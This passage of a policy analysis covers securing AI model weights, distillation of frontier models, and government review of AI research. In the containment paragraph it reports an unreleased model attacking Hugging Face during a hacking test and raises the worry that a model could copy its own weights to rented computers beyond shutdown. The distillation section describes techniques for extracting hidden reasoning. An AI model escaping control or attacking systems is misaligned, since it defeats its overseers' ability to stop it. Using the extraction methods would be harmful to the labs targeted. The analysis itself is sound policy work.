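Such a control applies mainly to companies that want to move a model abroad lawfully, for instance to a foreign data centre closer to their customers. The government can then refuse, or insist on better security at the foreign site. The control doesn't stop spies, who would take the weights without applying for a licence. The threshold would also have become outdated quickly. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Ho estimates, a company could use 10^25 operations to match a model that was at the threshold a year earlier, and would need no licence.

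### Testing security in a government facility

Fist and colleagues want the government to help labs reach Level 4 or 5. Under their proposal, the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a government body that tests AI models) would agree on security guidelines with federally funded research centres such as RAND. They would then build a computing cluster to those guidelines to test whether the guidelines work. In an emergency, a lab could move a highly sensitive model to the cluster.

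RAND estimates that a small proof-of-concept facility would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale one $277–345 million. At the $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, the full-scale facility would cost as much as 8,000 to 10,000 Nvidia chips, a tiny part of what a frontier lab uses. The RAND researchers are highly confident that such a facility could keep weights and algorithms confidential for five years using hardware already on the market.

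But the proposal's cost estimate is for a facility that runs finished models. A research cluster is harder to secure, because hundreds of people and thousands of agents constantly change the code and start new experiments. The proposal therefore protects weights more than algorithmic secrets.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a broader programme. It calls for a national effort across hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, with the White House coordinating the agencies over two to three years.

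A secure cluster would also help contain the models themselves. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face over the internet during a test of its hacking skills. OpenAI could shut the model down because it was still running on OpenAI's servers. Fist and colleagues worry that a future model might copy its own weights to rented computers, where nobody could reliably switch it off. A cap on outgoing data slows this kind of copying as well as theft by people.

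### How enforceable a security rule would be

The five questions from the section on chip controls give very different answers for the two assets.

| Question | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | Fair, if the lab monitors its outgoing data | Poor, since a conversation leaves no trace |
| Ease of counting | Good: the lab can list every copy | Poor: one idea exists in many forms |
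| Ability to withhold | Good until the first copy gets out | Only while few people know the secret |
| Parties to watch | A few labs and their data centres | The same labs, plus staff, former staff and suppliers |
| Speed of evasion | Months over a capped network, hours with a stolen disk | Minutes |

A government that required Level 4 security for weights would have only a handful of companies to inspect, much as it would at the top of the chip supply chain. Inspectors could check where the copies are, measure the cap and hire hackers to test the defences. RAND's levels would need some work first, because RAND offers them as benchmarks, not as a complete compliance standard. A rule for algorithmic secrets could require training, access lists and device bans, but an inspector could confirm that a lab had complied and still not know whether its best ideas had leaked.

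### Whether security slows acceleration

Better security slows followers who would otherwise steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much they steal now, so the size of this effect is unknown. The threat would grow as AI research becomes more automated, because a country that stole a model capable of doing AI research by itself could both catch up and use the model to develop better ones.

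The case for pacing depends on that lead. Fist and colleagues argue that American companies with a larger and safer lead could more easily justify moving computing power from automated research to safety work. But if the pressure on the leader comes from another American lab, protecting secrets from China does little to reduce it.

A security rule does not oblige the leader to use the time this way. A lab at Level 5 may run as many research agents as its chips allow. Any slowdown would be a side effect of compartments and isolated networks, and the lab would have a strong incentive to eliminate it.

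Security can also hide the work that outsiders most need to see. METR's attempt to measure acceleration relied on the public record of algorithmic improvements, which shrinks as labs disclose less. When a lab compartmentalizes its work, fewer employees understand that work as a whole, so fewer could tell outsiders about it. A lab can give cleared inspectors access, but each inspector is one more person who might leak secrets.

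There is also a technical conflict between security and verification, because equipment that lets outsiders verify what a data centre is computing may give attackers another way in. Fist and colleagues therefore propose one cluster built for maximum security and a separate one built for verification. Acharya and Delaney also recommend that the government both help defend labs and evaluate more of their internal models. The conflict is mostly theoretical for now. Existing commercial data centres are so far from Level 5 that Fist and colleagues think adding verification equipment wouldn't compromise their security.

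## Limits on distilling frontier models

A lab can keep its model's weights secret, but it has to show the model's answers to paying customers. A customer can save those answers and train another model on them. This gives a competitor a large set of examples of what a stronger model does, but not the weights or the training methods. To limit distillation, a lab or a government has to control who becomes a customer or what customers do with the product.

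### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The process has four steps, most of which appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026):

1. The developer writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants. One of Anthropic's examples asks for data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning". The prompt is harmless by itself, but distillers send tens of thousands of variations.
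2. The developer collects the teacher's answers and, where it can, the reasoning traces, in which the model works through the problem first. If the lab hides the traces, a distiller may ask the model to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.
3. The developer filters the results. With code, for instance, it can run the programs and throw away those that fail.
4. The developer trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

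In the last step, the training program adjusts the student's weights so that it predicts the teacher's text better. Take a prompt *x* and an answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. If *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token, the program tries to reduce this sum:

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

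A reasoning trace adds many tokens to the sum, and they show how to reach the answer as well as what it is.

A developer can also use the teacher to grade answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude do this with a marking scheme. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student improves through trial and error without copying any of the teacher's text.

Distillation transfers reasoning skills well. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes training a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by large-scale trial and error.

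Reasoning traces make distillation much more effective. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 (2026) reports a test by Anthropic in which a student model that learned from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student that saw only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, failing over 40% more tasks. That student still did well, which suggests that hiding the traces removes only part of what a distiller can gain.

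Anthropic expects distilled models to lose most of the teacher model's protections against misuse. Some of those protections are filters outside the model, which distillation doesn't copy. Distillation also doesn't teach the student model's developers how to invent the next training method.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank SCSP.

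| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. In Moonshot's case, that data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These figures come from Anthropic itself, and SCSP cautions that nobody has verified them independently.

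Alibaba's campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, and each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy office worker might have. A lab therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts, and distillers make this harder by buying access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

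Google also reported a single distillation campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026)).

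In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It alleges that the four companies above, along with StepFun and Z.AI, extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

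The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxy services that pass a customer's requests to an American model and hide where they came from. If a lab blocks one route, the distiller's software switches to another. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, which costs less than paying for each request.

Some details of the advisory are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Both came out after that period and long after R1, so they could only have helped with later versions. For Moonshot, it lists GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so nobody needs a false account to use it.

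Better evidence that the practice is widespread comes from China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

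### Why existing law does little

Labs rely first on their terms of service. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the February campaigns broke both that restriction and its terms. Anthropic can close an account at once, but Just Security notes that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. A lawsuit is less practical because the name on the account may be false, a reseller may stand between the lab and the distiller, and a company with few assets in the United States can ignore an American judgment. The terms also don't bind someone who buys a finished dataset from the account holder.

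The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose doesn't break this law, which probably protects a paying customer who trains their own model on a frontier model's answers. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against someone who returns under a false name after a ban, but they would still have to find and arrest that person. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, thinks the Act and civil trade secret law would probably be inadequate against coordinated, state-backed extraction.

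Trade secret law is better suited to the theft of files than to the copying of answers that a lab sells to any customer, although hidden reasoning traces might qualify as trade secrets. Copyright is weaker still, because US law protects only works with a human author, so a lab can hardly claim copyright in text that its model wrote. A lab that sued over training on its outputs would also undermine its own defence against writers and artists who object to training on their work.

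Sanctions can reach companies that courts can't. The main option is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US exporters may not supply without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added any company to the list in response to the distillation allegations. Z.AI's record suggests that listing wouldn't be enough to stop distillation. BIS listed the company in January 2025 for other reasons, and the September advisory alleges that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

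A harsher option is to freeze a company's assets and ban Americans from dealing with it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports using such powers, but warns that they would affect payments, hosting and licences, including for US firms whose products run on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sanctions on one lab also don't stop others from learning from the models it has already released.

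### The bills in Congress

The most ambitious proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models and the resellers that help them. The government would publish their names, and a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets.

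Just Security sees this discretion as an advantage, because a threat that the president can withdraw gives a lab a reason to stop. The Center for Data Innovation wants a narrower bill. It mainly objects that the definition of extraction relies heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts, so a company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its own terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes an alternative that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The government would also have to publish a summary of its evidence against each company, and the law would protect open-source development and safety research.

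The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. It might become law as part of the annual defence bill. Otherwise it expires with this Congress in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A second, softer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, made it public in October. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes ordinary sharing between developers. The bill is new and well behind H.R. 8283, and companies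 could ignore the standards even if it passed.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would relax antitrust law so that labs can share information about attackers, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Zhou describes two proposals to keep Chinese models out of government systems, which would make distillation less profitable without making it harder. The Senate version also covers models that others distill from the banned ones.

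### The labs' own defences

Most limits on distillation so far have come from the labs, while Congress is still debating the issue. Anthropic has tightened identity checks in programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often used them to open accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's own estimate and excludes any extraction it didn't detect.

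These measures mostly protect the reasoning traces. Developers who opened accounts after 31 August 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation with the newest models, which distillers had done to extract hidden reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Two classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, screen for extraction attempts, including requests to translate the reasoning into another language. Accounts with repeated attempts get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged them for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

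Limits on distillation affect honest customers too. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, or fewer than 1,000 in every million, and customers pay for those requests. Anthropic also warns developers that they may have to change software that shortens long conversations, inserts reminders or switches tools partway through. The company gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Any lab has a financial reason to do less about distillation, since distillers pay for what they use.

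Countermeasures that secretly weaken a model can lead researchers who test it to publish wrong results. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that changed the model's answers. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that they targeted suspected distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives a different account, in which Anthropic openly sent suspected distillers to a weaker model and silently restricted work on developing frontier models. Anthropic promised to make the safeguards visible, which also makes them easier to probe. Three months later the NSA, CISA and FBI advised labs to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, which would create the same problem.

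One lab's defences can also send distillers to a competitor, so Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar protections.

### How much of the followers' progress it explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic is a little more careful, attributing Chinese labs' advances to distillation "in significant part". Harrigan thinks followers can stay 6 to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10% of the spending.

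Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks Washington exaggerates the importance of distillation. According to Fedasiuk, it helped Chinese labs get started with reasoning models, but R1's efficiency gain came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot worked out for itself how to make many agents cooperate. Fedasiuk therefore expects that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". Just Security favours sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab.

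The timing counts against the strongest claims about distillation. In SCSP's report, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capabilities index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up came before the documented campaigns, and the gap grew while several of them were under way. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown more without distillation.

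The amounts of data help reconcile the two views. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would come to 1.5 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, nearly ten thousand times as many. Distilled answers can't replace pre-training at that scale, but they matter in the later phases of training, where the R1 experiment showed that fewer than a million good examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning. A lab could therefore get much of its model's coding skill by distilling a competitor's model and still have built most of its own model independently.

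The best evidence that limits on distillation slow followers comes from Z.AI, which planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. Better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to one anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new rule on renting chips could push the release into 2027. In the same month, Z.AI built another model on one it already had and released it, saying that the new model matched others three times its size. GLM-5.5 has been delayed by weeks so far, and a single source can't show how much of that delay the safeguards caused.

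### Objections to restricting distillation

Many researchers object that distillation is a standard method. Labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Fedasiuk notes that American labs also distil Chinese open-weight ones. A general ban would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn saved answers into training data. Fedasiuk proposes punishing the fraud rather than the technique. This is a sensible legal distinction, but a follower that gets its data through honest customers in a permitted country learns just as much without committing any obvious fraud.

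Critics also accuse the labs of hypocrisy. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and normal industry practice begins, and American labs face several lawsuits from media organisations and artists who say the labs trained on their work without permission or payment. The labs can answer that reading public web pages is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. That answers the charge of fraud better than the complaint about fairness, since the writers didn't agree to the use of their work either. For pacing, though, it hardly matters who deserves to own the outputs, because a limit on distillation slows followers just as much if the leader's own conduct was questionable.

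Limits on distillation could also hinder academic research. University groups use strong models' answers to train small models they can afford to study, and safety researchers need to send a model many similar prompts, which can look like a distillation attack. An exemption for this work would need identity checks, because distillers have already exploited the accounts that labs set aside for students and researchers. Those checks put off some of the people the exemption is meant to help.

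### How enforceable limits on distillation are

A lab can see every request it receives, so a breach of limits on distillation is easier to detect than a leaked idea. But the lab may not recognise the pattern of distillation until the distiller has collected millions of answers, and a regulator would have to rely on the lab's records. Once the student model is trained, it is even harder to prove where its skills came from.

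Requests and tokens are easy to count, but regulators lack a threshold for identifying distillation, because a large software company may send as many requests as a distiller. The relevant count is the total across all the accounts that one organisation controls, and transfer stations exist to hide that total.

A lab can withhold any answer from its model, as a cloud operator can cut off rented chips, but it can't take back answers it has already given. Only a few labs have models worth distilling, but a regulator would also have to watch cloud platforms, resellers and tens of thousands of accounts, many of them outside the United States.

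Distillers can evade an account ban in hours. The newer defences seem to have lasted longer, since Z.AI was reportedly still struggling with them in late November, but distillers have adapted before. A new way of extracting reasoning can work on every account until the lab notices, while a follower who smuggles a chip gains only that chip.

Limits on distillation do not constrain the leading lab, and the threat of copying may encourage it to release less. Distillers cannot copy a model that a lab keeps for internal use, but the lab can still use it to help develop the next model.

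## Government review of AI research before publication

A government could slow the spread of new AI methods by requiring researchers to submit their work before publication, then delaying or forbidding the papers that would help rivals most. A company can learn from a paper just by reading it, whereas distilling a frontier model takes accounts, money and thousands of prompts. No US law requires such review for AI research in general, but the US government has tried versions of it for patents, nuclear weapons, cryptography and virology. In late 2026 it reportedly asked three AI companies to suspend one kind of research.

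### How mandatory review could work

Going by the older schemes and by what American courts demand of them, a law might set up this procedure:

1. Researchers submit any paper, code or talk describing a way to train general-purpose models with at least 25% less computing power. They do this before posting a draft online, since a draft gives away as much as the final version.
2. A civilian office, advised by the intelligence agencies, screens the submissions and clears most of them within ten days.
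3. Scientists with security clearances read the rest. They ask whether publication would probably give a foreign developer a serious advantage that it would not soon gain by itself.
4. Within 30 days the office clears the paper, asks for cuts or asks for a delay of up to six months. If it misses the deadline, the authors may publish.
5. If the authors refuse, the government has to persuade a judge, who rules within two weeks.

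Suppose a small team at an American university finds a way of ordering training data that reaches the same performance with 40% less computing power. Training becomes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Ho guesses, the field would make the same gain in log(1.67) ÷ log(10) = 0.22 years, or about 12 weeks. If it improves threefold a year, the gain would take about 24 weeks. Withholding the paper would delay a follower by roughly 12 to 24 weeks, unless it found an equally good method sooner.

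The reviewers struggle to apply their test because the team could afford only small experiments, and a method's advantage can change with scale, as the transformer's did. To find out how much this method would help at the frontier, the office would have to pay for a large experiment or ask a frontier lab to run one, and the lab would then learn the method.

On day 30 the office asks the authors to publish their results without the rule for ordering the data. They refuse because nobody could check the results without it. The government goes to court, where one of the students, a foreign citizen without a security clearance, can't see the evidence about their own work. Before the judge rules, a group in Zurich posts nearly the same method and the case becomes pointless. If the professor had taken the idea to a frontier lab instead, the lab could have used it at once, because the law covers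 publication but not use.

The number of papers would be manageable. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Screening them at 15 minutes each would take about 5,000 hours, nearly a year's work for three people. Recognising the important ones would be harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress. But the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer presented it mainly as a method for machine translation, and an official might well have cleared it in the first ten days.

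### What earlier schemes achieved

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a US agency can have the patent office freeze an application and forbid the inventor to publish or use the invention. The order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years, many on work the government paid for. Scher and colleagues note that hundreds have covered cryptography. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one of these in 1978, but officials withdrew it within months after protests. In 1987 three researchers in Israel received another for a method they had already presented at conferences, and officials soon withdrew that one too. AI researchers can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent.

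The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. In March 1979 a federal judge used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the author had based largely on public sources. Six months later a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court has decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. Secrecy would matter more for training methods than it did for bombs, because a reader who knew a bomb's design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas many companies already own the chips to try out a new training method.

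The NSA relied on persuasion with academic cryptographers. In 1981 a study group of university representatives and agency staff recommended voluntary review, in which authors would send their papers to the NSA, which could request changes but not require them. Davida sat on the group and dissented. The arrangement gave the NSA an early look at new work, but it didn't stop open cryptography from growing into the field that now protects online commerce. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request. Someone who had received a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

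In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of the American technology reaching the Soviet Union. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and an agency that wants to keep federally funded research secret should classify it. Universities still rely on the directive, but it isn't a statute, so a president could replace it without Congress.

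The bird flu dispute of 2011–12 tested the idea of publishing a result without its method. Two teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details, but nobody found a workable way to get them to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, and both papers had appeared in full by June. The review delayed them by about half a year. Its more lasting effect was that the US government began screening such experiments at the funding stage, because many people already know what is in a paper by the time it is ready.

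### What the Constitution and the export rules allow

An order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts are more hostile to such orders than to punishment after publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The judge in the *Progressive* case thought an article on the hydrogen bomb met that standard. A paper on efficient training probably wouldn't, because any harm depends on who uses the method, how many chips they have and what they build with it.

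Courts also look at procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly and, if it wants to forbid something, to go to court itself and carry the burden of proof there. The deadlines in the procedure above come from that ruling. In 1999 a federal appeals panel applied it to export rules that had stopped the mathematician Daniel Bernstein from posting encryption code, and found them unconstitutional. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the opinion, and the government loosened the rules before a final decision.

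Today's export regulations mostly avoid this problem because they do not cover published information, or technology that arises from fundamental research which the researchers intend to publish. A university can therefore post a training method for readers in China without a licence, though it may lose the exemption if it gives a sponsor a veto over publication. Congress could narrow the exemption for AI, but scientists would then need a licence to publish, and Bernstein's argument would apply again.

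To have a chance of surviving in court, a statute would therefore have to define the covered methods narrowly, exempt anything already public, and make the government prove to a judge within weeks that publication would cause a specific and serious harm, and even then it might fail. Review that researchers agree to in advance is legally safer. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. The government could ask for similar promises from researchers who accept its money, security clearances or computer time, though researchers with other sources of funding could decline.

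### The NSA's request to stop cryptography research

The most recent case also relies on the companies' consent, as far as outsiders know. Over several months in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

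Accounts differ on what happened next. VandeHei calls it unclear whether every lab complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, says that all three did, Anthropic from October and Google from November. It also reports that the NSA has shown the companies draft rules, which would:

- require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
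- give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking results
- limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be binding or who would enforce them.

On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timing. They were also adding safeguards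 so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks, but the statement doesn't mention a pause.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described one attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, while its code-breaking research was reportedly on hold, Anthropic published findings on lattices, the mathematics behind much post-quantum encryption. The companies seem to be withholding results that threaten working systems and publishing the rest, which is close to how security researchers normally treat software bugs.

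In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) welcomes coordination with security agencies over disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. Goldwasser argues that cryptography became trustworthy because people kept attacking it in public, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. The essay discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites the essay with approval, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to make these decisions.

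One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and Chinese labs kept working on the same problems, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. Fist and colleagues estimate the lead at eight months, which would make the loss less serious. Some foreign cryptographers could also lose access to their own results, like the student in the invented example.

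Secrecy about a weakness in encryption needs to last only until people replace the encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Secrecy about a better training method would have no such end date, because there is nothing to repair. The point about containment applies fully to training methods, but Goldwasser's point about public scrutiny applies only in part. Publishing a training method helps outsiders study how models work but doesn't give them a defence against stronger models.

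An informal arrangement also lacks the safeguards that courts demand of a formal one. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, "like a secret regulatory regime". A company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse its requests. There is no published test or deadline, and an academic whose collaborators at a lab have to stop work has nowhere to appeal.

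### Whom review would slow

Frontier labs publish detailed descriptions of what their new models can do but little about how they trained them, so review before publication would mainly affect universities, nonprofits and companies that release open models. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, while roughly 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

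Review would hurt the leading lab somewhat, because its researchers read other people's papers. But a US law would cover only authors within reach of US courts. Chinese labs have published a good deal about their methods, including DeepSeek's report on R1, and American labs could still read that work. A strict law might even help the leading lab by pushing talented academics into AI labs, the only places where they could use their ideas quickly.

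How much trailing developers would lose if research were withheld depends on what drives software progress, which is unsettled. Those with few chips would lose little if the big gains appear only at large scale, and more if the gains come from better data and low-compute improvements to the later stages of training.

Automating AI research probably makes government review before publication less effective. A lab running thousands of research agents can try more ideas in a month than a university department can in years, so it is more likely to rediscover a withheld method.

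### Making labs publish instead

A different approach would force labs to share their research. A lab that discovers a better method gains a lead over its competitors. If it had to publish the method immediately, its competitors would gain as much, and the lab would have less reason to fund the research.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring each lab to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research and to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. The share might start at 5% and rise to 25%. The publication requirement is meant to spare regulators from judging whether a project is really about safety, which is difficult because much research improves both safety and capabilities. A lab that used this share for capability work would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its rivals.

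The proposal acknowledges that labs won't want to use their real production code in experiments they have to publish, and that safety research on other code may be less relevant. It would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture and let researchers ask outside auditors for further redactions. A lab could use any of these exceptions to hide a capability gain, so the auditors would need to see the unredacted work.

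*AI 2040*, an earlier scenario from AI Futures Project, would make nearly all AI research public under an agreement between the United States and China. The group considers this less desirable if the United States acts alone, because it would give American methods to Chinese labs. That matters less if those labs would steal the methods anyway.

Publication would still leave labs some private rewards. A lab that had to share a method that saves 40% on a $1 billion training run would lose its lead but still save $400 million. Labs would keep looking for savings that pay for themselves, but would probably cut back on long, risky projects pursued mainly to get ahead. Followers would speed up as the leader slowed down, which is the opposite of review's effect. Chip controls would limit that speed-up if the new methods work best at large scale. The proposal concerns research methods, and rules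 on reporting risks to the government can work without making any method public.

### Banning research by treaty

Both review and compulsory publication leave labs free to do the research. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prohibit some of it worldwide. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The agreement includes the research ban because better methods would make these limits less effective. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the upper limit in four years would match one using 81 times as much compute today. At Ho's tenfold rate, the same gain would take less than two years.

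Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways of spreading training across sites that inspectors don't monitor
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that governments would monitor it. Countries would have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Medical AI, robots for specific tasks and similar applications would remain legal, but they would be hard to separate from restricted work. The transformer, for example, began as a tool for translation.

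Article IX covers verification. Each country would set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of secret research.

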